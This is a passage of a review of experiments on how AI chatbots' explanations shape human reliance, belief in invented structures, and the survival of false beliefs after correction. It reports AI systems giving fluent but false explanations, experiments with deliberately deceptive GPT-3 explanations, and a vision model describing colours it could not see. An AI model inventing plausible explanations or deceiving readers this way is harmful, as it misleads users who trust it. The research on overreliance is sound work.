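When explanations act as a cue, readers accept more of both the right and wrong answers and are no better at telling them apart. If half the chatbot's answers are right, readers' accuracy falls by only about two percentage points, even though they accept 69% of the wrong answers instead of 50%. Measuring only accuracy can therefore miss a large rise in overreliance.

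Both measures track which answers people accept. None of the experiments below tested whether people had learned the explanation, so they provide only indirect evidence about belief in an invented structure.

### The same answer with and without reasons

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil (the correct answer is no). With each question, people saw one reply from "Theta", which the researchers introduced as a prototype similar to ChatGPT. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants never learned which. Some replies gave only the answer, while others added a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The last two columns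 of the table are calculated from the percentages using the formulas above.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Discriminability | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Discriminability starts below zero because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers sounded more likely than its right ones. Explanations made people more willing to agree with Theta, lowering the criterion by about a quarter of a point with or without sources. They did not clearly make people better at spotting its mistakes, since discriminability did not change consistently. We would expect this pattern if explanations acted as a cue.

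People often seem to defer even to unexplained answers. In the pilot study, fewer than half of people got each of these questions right without help, whereas in the main experiment 67% did when Theta gave the right answer without reasons. The comparison is rough because the main experiment had no unaided group. Adding explanations raised agreement with wrong answers by only about five percentage points.

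The explanations had a much larger effect on whether people wrote a follow-up question. People wrote one 65% of the time after a bare wrong answer, compared with 28% after an explained one. This fits Nguyen's idea that people stop investigating when a subject seems clear. However, the obvious question after a one-line answer is why it should be true, so some of the drop may only mean that Theta had already answered that question.

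Experiments on false news have found similar results. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after seeing feedback from an AI system. Some people saw only a label of "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. Some of the feedback was deliberately wrong. The researchers estimated that a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The label alone therefore accounted for about 70% of the total effect in both cases.

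The label and the explanation may also work in different ways. People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by a wrong label, but their trust made no significant difference to the added effect of an explanation. If explanations worked only by encouraging people to defer to the AI, they should have had the most effect on those who trusted it most. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test made no significant difference either.

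Danry and colleagues also claim that deceptive explanations change beliefs more than honest ones do. They didn't preregister that comparison, and honest explanations probably had less room to change beliefs. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point, but a deceptive explanation could move them down by three. The result therefore doesn't show that people find false arguments more convincing. The earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports 1,192 participants, about twice as many as the published version. The extra participants probably judged trivia statements instead of headlines, since the published version mentions ratings of both but bases its main results on the headlines.

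### Longer and more forceful explanations

If explanations act as a cue, a longer one might persuade people more even when it doesn't help them judge the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, as part of a study with 301 participants. People read a language model's explanations of its answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Most of them knew too little about the exam subjects to judge the answers themselves. In the experiments that varied length, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, adds that the longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

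People also overestimated how often the models were right. But Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, including many where it was low, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants who expected a chatbot to do better may have been reasoning sensibly from experience. A stronger result is that the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the participants did. Those probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

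Forceful writing doesn't seem to add much to an ordinary explanation. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave 320 people short profiles and asked them to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. One group saw nothing else, and the others also got a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. To produce the extreme explanations, the researchers asked GPT-4o for propaganda and logical fallacies. One described a 28-year-old executive "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

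Marusich and colleagues expected people to follow the AI more often and become less accurate as the explanations became more persuasive. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with a bare prediction, but the extreme explanations had less effect, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, even though the AI was usually right and some groups followed it more often. An unplanned analysis suggests this was because much of the increase came on predictions the AI got wrong. This roughly matches the made-up example, where accuracy barely changes while overreliance rises.

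Explanations also sway AI systems that judge other systems' answers, although this isn't evidence about people. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions about images such as charts and medical scans. Adding a plain explanation reduced how often they rejected wrong answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points, and right answers by 10.7 points. The models became more willing to accept any answer (their criterion fell by 0.39), with no clear change in their average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discriminability). Deliberately persuasive arguments worked no better than plain explanations. Empty explanations made the models slightly less willing to accept an answer, whereas people in the photocopier study let someone go first who only said they had "to make copies".

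### Explanations that contradict themselves

An explanation can also reveal that an answer is wrong. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with a wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. Without an explanation, they agreed 73% of the time.

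Readers therefore paid some attention to what the explanations contained. This counts against the view that people stop judging, since a person who had stopped would not do the division. But most people still agreed with the contradictory answers. Kim and colleagues also didn't assign contradictions at random; they occurred in the explanations for three particular questions, and people might have doubted those answers anyway.

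*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found the same weakness and the same partial protection in an earlier experiment. People checked claims that online crowdworkers had written to fool other people. They judged 74% of the claims correctly with ChatGPT's explanations, compared with 59% without help. But when the explanation was wrong, they judged only 35% correctly, compared with 49% for people who had no help with the same claims. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it used GPT-3.5 and had only 16 people in each group. It also had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the drop from 49% to 35% could come from either the verdict or the explanation.

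When people rejected one of ChatGPT's wrong explanations, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former chief justice of the United States, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader could see that this supported the claim without knowing anything about Hughes.

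Danry and colleagues likewise found that explanations misled people less when the reasons didn't support the conclusion. Their participants could notice a gap in the logic without knowing whether the headline was true. But Glenberg and colleagues' students often missed contradictions they had been told to look for. Those contradictions may have been harder to find than the ones used by Kim and colleagues, who expected most people to be able to notice them because the explanations were short and needed no special knowledge.

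Checking an explanation for contradictions does little to protect people against a consistent invention such as the retry queue. People who learn to check might even trust such an explanation more when they find none.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In some experiments, explanations did help people catch an AI's mistakes. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared visual puzzles with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In the puzzles, people choose the missing panel in a three-by-three grid of shapes. In the logic questions, they reason about a short written argument.

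In the first experiment, explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. The 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing an AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of that answer. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence stayed about the same after the AI's answer, at 3.6 out of 5, and rose to 3.8 after the explanation. Some of the explanations were written by a language model, but others were heat maps of the parts of the image that mattered most to the AI, so the result doesn't apply only to written explanations.

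Cohen and colleagues then compared separate groups of 20 people, who each solved ten puzzles or ten logic questions. The AI was right on six of the ten. A participant corrected the AI by rejecting its wrong answer and choosing the right one.

| What people saw | Accuracy on puzzles | Accuracy on logic questions | Agreed with right answers (logic) | Corrected wrong answers (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
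| AI's answer only | 53.5% | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | not tested | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the AI's probabilities | 60.5% | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the logic questions, the language model's explanations helped people accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones. The explanations seem to have informed people, because a mere cue to trust the model would have led them to accept more wrong answers too. On the puzzles, people who saw the model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its wrong answers, while those who saw its probabilities corrected 37.5%.

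The paper describes the puzzle result inconsistently. According to the abstract, explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the AI's errors, but the discussion reports that the differences in recovery were not statistically significant. The paper also gives the same test statistics for accuracy and recovery in both group comparisons, which looks like a mistake. With 20 people and four wrong AI answers each, the recovery rates are based on 80 decisions. On the logic questions, people corrected the AI 38 times with the model's explanations and 22 times without any.

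Accuracy on the logic questions improved by 24 percentage points, a much larger gain that is harder to dismiss. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it helps when the problem and the explanation are both in words. A reader can compare a sentence about an argument with the argument itself, but has to translate a sentence about rotating shapes back into a picture. Similarly, in the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a line on the maze helped people more than a list of directions.

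This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the experts' explanations, which were also in words but helped much less. They may have been harder to follow, since participants rated them 3.7 out of 5 for clarity and the language model's 4.4. If so, fluency may have helped people reason about a problem in front of them. The two kinds of problem also differed in the models and explanations used, so the experiments can't establish why explanations worked better for one than the other.

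People can do better on a test with a language model's help and still misjudge how well they did. Koch describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people answered LSAT-style questions with a model's help. They scored about three points higher than people normally do without help, but overestimated their scores by about four points.

### Evidence beside the explanation

Unlike explanations, sources made Theta's users more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. This raised discriminability from −0.33 to 0.15, while the criterion barely changed. The sources were real pages with mostly accurate information. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but opened none.

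Participants chose whether to open the sources, so those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people described their thoughts aloud while using ChatGPT. One asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until they discovered the mistake through the sources.

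If clicking is the obstacle, putting the evidence on the same page might help. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Each claim came with an AI's verdict and two short evidence documents that opened on the same page. People chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. A third saw a written explanation of the verdict that quoted or summarised the documents, another third saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest saw only the verdict and a percentage for its certainty.

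| What came with the verdict | Used it when it was right | Used it when it was wrong | Discriminability | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty only | 73% | 36% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71% | 32% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

Explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. Only three people never opened a document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. But people who saw explanations checked less. Just over half of them opened every document, compared with 83% of those who saw no explanation. Some people used the explanations to find mistakes, and one wrote that reading them could reveal "errors in the AI's logic".

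The study is also a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a University of Copenhagen doctoral thesis by one of the study's co-authors, so the two count as one piece of evidence. Warren and colleagues designed the study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small rise such as the one from 36% to 39%. Everyone could open the documents, so the study can't prove that access to them prevented overreliance. Its discriminability figures are not comparable with Theta's, because people answered different questions and could choose to do more research.

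Showing people source evidence alongside an AI explanation doesn't always help them judge a claim. In Si and colleagues' study, some people saw ChatGPT's explanation together with ten paragraphs from Wikipedia. When the explanation was wrong, they judged 43% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for people who saw only the paragraphs. The groups were too small to be sure of this difference, but adding the paragraphs clearly didn't eliminate overreliance on the explanation. The paragraphs came to nearly 1,900 words per claim, and in almost a fifth of cases they lacked some of the evidence readers needed.

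Evidence can also be convincing for poor reasons. Warren and colleagues hid the sources of their documents, and some participants tried to guess how reliable the documents were from details such as the use of statistics. A patient who looked for such details about bixonimania would have found a clinical trial and a prevalence figure, both made up.

### Whether the reader can check

In these results, the effect of an explanation seems to depend on whether readers can check it against something in view. Most of Theta's users didn't open a source, and the people who judged headlines or exam answers had only the AI's words to go on. Explanations made them more willing to agree, or more confident, without clearly improving their judgment. People who had a written argument in front of them used explanations to correct the AI, and people who had short documents beside the explanation didn't rely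 on the AI's mistakes significantly more than those who saw no explanation.

Seeing the material helps people check an explanation only if the comparison is manageable and settles the question. The visual puzzles were fully in view, but it is hard to compare a paragraph with a pattern of shapes. Marusich and colleagues' participants could confirm that the student's profile listed two absences, but the profile didn't show whether the student had passed. This is an interpretation of experiments that differed in many other ways, and none of them gave people the same explanations with and without the means to check them.

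If it is right, the accounts describe different situations more than different kinds of people. Deference explains why a bare answer persuades. When readers can't check an explanation, its ease and coherence account for much of the persuasion it adds. The view that readers weigh arguments well applies when they have something to compare the arguments with. A biased source can still mislead people who check sensibly if it also supplies the evidence they check, as ChatGPT did when it offered Allan Brooks the encryption keys he had supposedly cracked.

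The employee cannot see the code that would show whether there is a retry queue. All they have to go on is a missing report, which is what the explanation would lead them to expect.

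## Do readers take on the false structure, and does it survive correction?

An employee who agrees that the missing report is in the retry queue may have a mental model of the queue or may just be repeating the chatbot's answer. Most experiments on AI advice can't distinguish the two. The difference matters once the employee learns that the queue doesn't exist, because someone with a mental model may have more to correct than the answer itself. They may also have told a colleague not to rerun the report and moved large reports to quieter nights.

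### Questions about new cases

People use mental models to make predictions, so researchers can test whether someone believes in an invented structure by asking about new cases where that structure would behave differently from the real thing. These questions would test this for the sales-report program, which is really a script that skips any report that fails.

| Question | Someone who believes in the queue | What the script does |
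|---|---|---|
| A report fails at 2 a.m. and nobody touches it. Will it arrive by the evening? | Yes, if the database has a quiet spell | It never arrives |
| The company buys a faster database. Will failed reports arrive sooner? | Yes | They never arrive |
| The Austrian and Zambian reports both work. Which does the program produce first? | Can't tell | The Austrian one, because it works in alphabetical order |

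The chatbot's answer didn't mention a faster database, so a reader can't get the second question "right" by remembering a sentence. But asking about "the queue" would imply that there is one, and people can work out what an imaginary thing would do without believing in it, as fantasy readers do with magic. It is safer to ask what the program will do, accept "I don't know" as an answer, and pay people for correct predictions.

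### Predicting a chatbot's next answer

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses new cases to evaluate language models' explanations of their own answers. It defines an explanation's counterfactual simulatability as how well it lets people infer the model's answers to other questions, called counterfactuals. In one example, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. The further questions and answers below are mostly made up.

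| New question | What the explanation implies | What the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can swans fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No |
| Can ostriches fly? | Yes | No |
| Can bats swim? | Nothing | No |

Precision is the share of predictions that match the model's answers. The question about bats doesn't count, because the explanation gives no basis for a prediction. Two of the other four predictions match, so precision is 50%. In symbols,

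$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf{1}\,[\,h(x')=o_{x'}\,]$$

where *C*\* is the set of questions that allow a prediction, *h*(*x*′) is the reader's prediction for question *x*′, and *o*<sub>*x*′</sub> is the model's answer. The bracket counts as one when the two agree and zero when they don't.

Generality is how varied those questions are, measured as one minus the average similarity between any two of them. One way to measure similarity is to divide the number of words two questions share by the number of different words in the pair, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can swans fly?" share one word out of three. Every other pair does too, so the generality is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If the model had explained only that all eagles can fly, readers could have predicted its answers about golden eagles and bald eagles. Those two questions share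 two words out of four, so the generality would be only 0.5, but both predictions would probably be right.

In this example, a reader would mispredict half of the model's answers about birds, even though all of them are correct. These mispredictions lower precision, which measures whether people understand the model rather than whether they understand birds. In a real case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer.

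On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%. Both models are long out of date, so that figure is mostly of historical interest. The more lasting result is that an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.02). People rated plausibility by how factually correct and logical an explanation was, and different raters agreed moderately well. Plausible explanations were therefore no better than implausible ones for predicting what the model would do next.

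*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the method to tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as writing a summary. A reader who learns that a model tends to include people's names can't predict its exact words, but can expect names. The reader therefore predicts a set of possible outputs, and the prediction counts as correct if the real output is in that set.

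The same calculation works for explanations of other things if the predictions are compared with the thing's behaviour instead of a model's answers. In the sales-report questions above, both predictions that follow from believing in the queue are wrong, so the chatbot's explanation has a precision of zero. But this shows only what the explanation implies. Chen and colleagues told their raters to reason from the explanation even where they knew better, which makes the raters' predictions consistent, but those predictions do not show what the raters believed. To find out whether readers have taken on a false structure, researchers have to let them predict freely and see whether they predict what the explanation implies.

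### Videos about stored force

*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, 2022) examined a similar case, the old, popular and false belief that a moving object contains a store of force and stops when the force runs out. The store is an invented structure. An object needs no force to keep moving at a steady speed, and a bicycle slows down when the rider stops pedalling because friction acts on it.

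Kulgemeyer and Wittwer made two videos of just over two minutes, with the same visuals and narrator. Both used the example of a golf ball, which stopped because of friction in the correct video and because it had used up its stored force in the misleading one. They randomly assigned 149 trainee primary-school teachers in Germany to watch one of the videos. Most had taken no physics in their last three years of school. Before and after the video, the trainees answered nine multiple-choice questions about force, scored from 0 to 1. Each question had two correct options and two that would be correct if force worked as the misleading video described.

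| Group | Answers that fit the misconceptions, before | After | Correct answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading video | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Correct video | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

The misleading video almost doubled the misconception score. Students in both groups were about equally convinced that their video was correct and clear, that they understood force, and that they needed no more teaching about it. On a scale from 1 (most convinced) to 5 (least convinced), the averages were 1.66 for the misleading video and 1.71 for the correct one. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the misconceptions to feel more convincing because they match everyday experience, but the difference was not significant.

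The students had to choose explanations for nine situations or statements, so their answers are much better evidence of a false mental model than agreement with a single answer would be. Students who saw the misleading video chose as many correct options afterwards as before, which suggests that their model was muddled. They seem to have added the idea of stored force to what they already thought without replacing it.

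The result may not apply fully to a structure that readers have never heard of. The students already chose about a third of the misconception options before the video, and German speakers use the word for force, *Kraft*, almost interchangeably with those for power and energy. The video therefore built on an existing intuition, which an explanation of a retry queue mostly lacks. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer also kept the questions close to the videos, so some students may have been repeating what they had just heard. They told the misled group the truth only after the last test, so the experiment can't show how much of the false idea survived correction.

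### Feeling that one understands an AI

Two experiments on AI systems looked more closely at the feeling of understanding. Both used systems much simpler than current chatbots.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021), participants acted as private lenders on an imaginary website. An AI estimated the risk that each applicant would fail to repay, and coloured shading showed how much each fact about the applicant, such as having three children, had raised or lowered the estimate. Participants rated how well they understood the AI from 1 to 7. They then wrote down how it worked, predicted its estimates for new applicants, and saw how well they had done, rating their understanding again after each stage. Forty participants did this with a researcher present, and 107 did it alone online.

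| Stage | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing explanations | not measured | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its estimates | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, people got fewer than three of the eight predictions right, when guessing would have given about two. Taking the test hardly changed how well the online participants thought they understood the AI, and their ratings dropped only when they saw their scores. In the original research on the illusion of explanatory depth, writing an explanation had lowered ratings, but here the drop was clear only when a researcher was present. Those participants also spent longer on the task, so they may have noticed more gaps in their knowledge.

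People may therefore need to see the real outcome to discover that their mental model is poor. The explanations made people feel that the shading had helped them understand the AI, but the experiment can't establish whether it helped at all, because no group made predictions without explanations.

Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, used explanations that gave a false impression of what an AI could do. They asked AI systems questions about pictures with the colour removed, while 160 participants saw the same pictures in colour and didn't know about the change. Half the participants saw only the systems' answers, and half also saw an explanation. Sieker and colleagues used only questions that the systems answered correctly in colour and wrongly in grey, and hoped the explanations would reveal the problem. Participants rated the systems' abilities from 1 to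 5. The ratings below are for the grey pictures, averaged across the systems.

| Ability | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising colours | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Recognising shapes | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Overall competence | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Explanations raised every rating, including the one for colour. One system labelled a summer scene as autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". Its input contained no green, and it probably described the trees as green because trees usually are. A participant who checked the explanation against the colour picture would have found green trees and could reasonably have concluded that the system had seen their colour.

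However, the ratings were low with or without explanations, because the answers were wrong. Both groups also rated colour below shape, so they had some idea of where the fault was. And the higher rating for shape wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a grey picture still shows shapes. The study is good evidence that explanations can hide a fault, but it measured participants' opinions of the systems, not their predictions about what the systems would get wrong next.

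People who become less confident that they understand a topic haven't necessarily learned more about it. In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, 2025), 184 students watched a correct video about energy. About half then applied its ideas to new examples, such as a car driving uphill. Their rating of their own understanding fell from 3.6 to 3.3 out of 5, but they scored no better on a test of energy than students who had only watched the video. Some of the rating questions after the exercise were about the exercise instead of the video, which could account for part of the drop.

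### Firefighters who take risks

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested what happens when people who have taken on a false structure learn that the evidence for it was worthless. They gave Stanford students short accounts of two firefighters, one successful and one a failure, with each man's answers to a test of his willingness to take risks. The successful firefighter was the risk-taker for some students and the cautious one for others. The students looked for the connection between risk-taking and success.

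The second experiment used data from 60 students. One group then wrote an explanation of the connection they had found. Many described a brave firefighter rescuing people while a timid one stood by, or a careful firefighter weighing the danger before acting. The researchers then told these students that both firefighters were fictitious. A second group was told the same without having written an explanation, and a third went on believing the cases were real.

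All the students then gave their own views on the true connection. They estimated how often good and bad firefighters choose the risky option, did the same for five new test questions, and predicted whether four new trainees would succeed. The table compares students who had seen a successful risk-taker with those who had seen a successful cautious firefighter. A larger gap between the two groups means the cases had more influence on their beliefs.

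| What happened before the questions | Gap in estimated risk-taking (points, out of 200) | Gap on new test questions (points, out of 200) | Gap in predictions about trainees (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still thought the cases were real | 111 | 81 | 5.2 |
| Wrote an explanation, then learned the cases were fictitious | 74 | 68 | 3.8 |
| Learned the cases were fictitious, no explanation | 54 | 36 | 0.8 |

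The column of predictions about trainees is the most useful, because the students had to apply their theory to people they had never read about. Nearly three-quarters of the original gap remained among students who had written an explanation, while the gap among those who hadn't was small and not statistically significant. Writing an explanation therefore seems to have left students with something they could keep using after the evidence for it was withdrawn, as one would expect of a mental model.

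The students understood what the researchers had told them and did not doubt it. They could describe it when questioned, but they considered it irrelevant because the connection seemed true anyway. One student who had seen a successful risk-taker doubted that the experiment would work, thinking it impossible to convince anyone of the opposite.

The students weren't necessarily unreasonable. Looking for a connection may have led them to real reasons why brave or careful firefighters do well, and those reasons don't depend on the two cases. Anderson and colleagues accept this, but point out that chance decided which connection each student saw, and that the two opposite theories can't both be right. The researchers also didn't know the true connection, so they could only withdraw their evidence, not say that the students' theories were false. An employee who learns that the chatbot was guessing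 is in a similar position, but one who learns that there is no queue has a much stronger reason to stop believing in it.

Each cell of the table compares two groups of only ten students. The students also wrote their own explanations, whereas a chatbot's users get one ready-made. The first experiment gives some evidence that an explanation's content matters, because belief persisted more among students who had given a general cause than among those who had just restated the two cases. The second experiment showed the same pattern, but it was weaker and not significant. A chatbot's explanation normally supplies a cause, so it could have a similar effect.

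### What caused the warehouse fire

People can also keep using a claim after learning that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. The standard experiment comes from *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), and *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) describes the procedure. American students read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire that may have started with a short circuit in a closet. Some read that the closet had contained carelessly stored flammable materials, and later that it had in fact been empty. The others read only that it was empty.

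Both groups remembered the messages about equally well. But when they answered questions about the fire, those who had read about the materials referred to them more often, a large difference of about one and a half standard deviations. Readers could apparently know that the closet was empty and still use the materials to explain the fire.

Laurent and colleagues repeated the experiment online in French, with 21 people who read the false report and 23 who didn't. For each question, such as where the explosions had probably happened, participants divided ten points among four possible answers. As in the original experiment, those who had read the false report gave more points to the answers that depended on it.

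One weakness of the comparison is that only one group had read about paint and gas cylinders. Some people in that group may have used the idea because it was in their minds, not because they still believed it. Laurent and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Connor Desai and Reimers in which the control group read that a closet "reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had been empty. This group referred to the paint and gas as often as the group that had first read the false report. Connor Desai and Reimers thought mentioning the materials was enough to influence the control group. Laurent and colleagues reply that people might have thought of such materials anyway, or that the correction might have worked in the other group. If mentioning something is enough, the sentence "There is no retry queue" could give an employee who had never heard of the queue the idea that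 there might be one.

Johnson and Seifert found in *Memory and Discredited Information* that people who received a correction immediately relied on the false claim as much as those who received it later. An older explanation they describe can't fully account for this. It holds that readers have already drawn conclusions from the false claim when the correction arrives, and can't find and change them all. A reader told about paint in the closet may have concluded that the smoke was toxic and the owner careless, and may keep both ideas after accepting that there was no paint. If this were the whole explanation, an early correction should work better, because readers would have drawn fewer conclusions.

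They also found that the effect shrank when people received another explanation to replace the false one. Without the flammable materials, nothing in the story explains why the fire was so fierce, so readers have a reason to go on using them. Evidence of arson, for example, would give readers another explanation. In the same way, telling someone that the script skips any report that fails explains why a report is missing, while telling them only that there is no retry queue does not. A person with pink eyelids who learns that bixonimania doesn't exist will probably find it easier to give up the diagnosis if a doctor can identify an allergy instead.

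Sometimes there is no other explanation to offer in place of a false one. If a model invents a rule for random numbers, the correct answer is that there is no rule, which readers may find less satisfying. A doctor who rejects a false explanation for a patient's pink eyelids may not know the real cause.

Corrections worked better in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, perhaps because GPT-4o argued against the false claims instead of just retracting them. The measures also differed, since participants in the conspiracy experiments rated how true they thought the theory was. The warehouse experiments suggest that people can reject a claim when asked about it directly but still use it to explain something else, so ratings alone could make a correction look more complete than it is.

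### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments gave people an AI-written explanation of a wholly invented structure and later tested what they inferred from it. The physics videos dealt with a false idea that many students already half believed, and the students were tested within the hour. The firefighter and warehouse experiments tested what survives a correction, but the firefighter theories might have been true, and the warehouse story involved ordinary things, such as paint and gas, that were not in the warehouse.

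A researcher could fill this gap with a small, unfamiliar program like the one that produces the sales reports. Some people would get a bare answer about why a report was missing, some would get the false explanation that involves a retry queue, and some would get a true explanation of the script. Everyone would then predict what the program does in new cases. If explanations give people a false mental model, the second group should make more of the mistakes that follow from believing in the queue than the first group does. A fourth group that got no answer would show how many people assume there is a retry queue without being told about one.

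The researcher could test the same people again a week later, to see whether they had formed a lasting mental model or only remembered the chatbot's words, and then correct them. Some would hear only that there is no queue, and the rest would also hear that the script skips failed reports. A final set of predictions would show whether people who heard only the first correction still expected a failed report to arrive by itself, even if they agreed that the queue didn't exist.

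## Which remedies work, and what that says about the cause

Until somebody runs such an experiment, tests of remedies offer indirect evidence about why people believe false explanations. Each of the four accounts suggests a different remedy.

| Why people believe a false explanation | What should help |
|---|---|
| They take ease and coherence for truth | Plainer, less polished text |
| They stop judging once they have an answer | Making them answer first |
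| They reason sensibly from a biased source | Evidence from an independent source |
| They weigh arguments well but have little to go on | Better arguments and quick feedback |

A remedy can also work for some other reason. If people reject more wrong answers after a thirty-second wait, they may have used the time to think, or the wait may have made the system seem unreliable. In the second case, they should reject more right answers too.

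In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review experiments on AI errors and distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Most of the experiments measured only reliance, but people can doubt an answer and still rely on it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted false information in a chatbot's answers and also gave the 77 participants a search engine. Some participants hesitated over the false information but still accepted it.

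### Warnings

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested a general warning on 419 people. Each person read 18 answers from GPT-3.5: six true, six with a subtle fabrication and six with an obvious one. For example, "white" in one true answer became a "pale violet hue" in the subtle version and, in the obvious one, a neon green that space agencies kept secret. About half the participants saw the warning, which said that the answers might contain inaccurate information. Everyone rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as spotting a fabrication.

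| Answer | Rating, no warning | Rating, warning | Spotted, no warning | Spotted, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | | |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Obvious fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warning made people doubt false answers more without making them doubt true ones. But the effect was small, and people still missed about two-thirds of the subtle fabrications. It also had no significant effect on which answers they liked or chose to share. Participants had to rate the accuracy of every answer, and two-thirds of the answers were false, so they had more reason to look for errors than most chatbot users do.

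General warnings were less effective in other experiments that Blanchard and colleagues review. Kıyak and colleagues found that the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but didn't significantly reduce the influence of the particular falsehoods they read.

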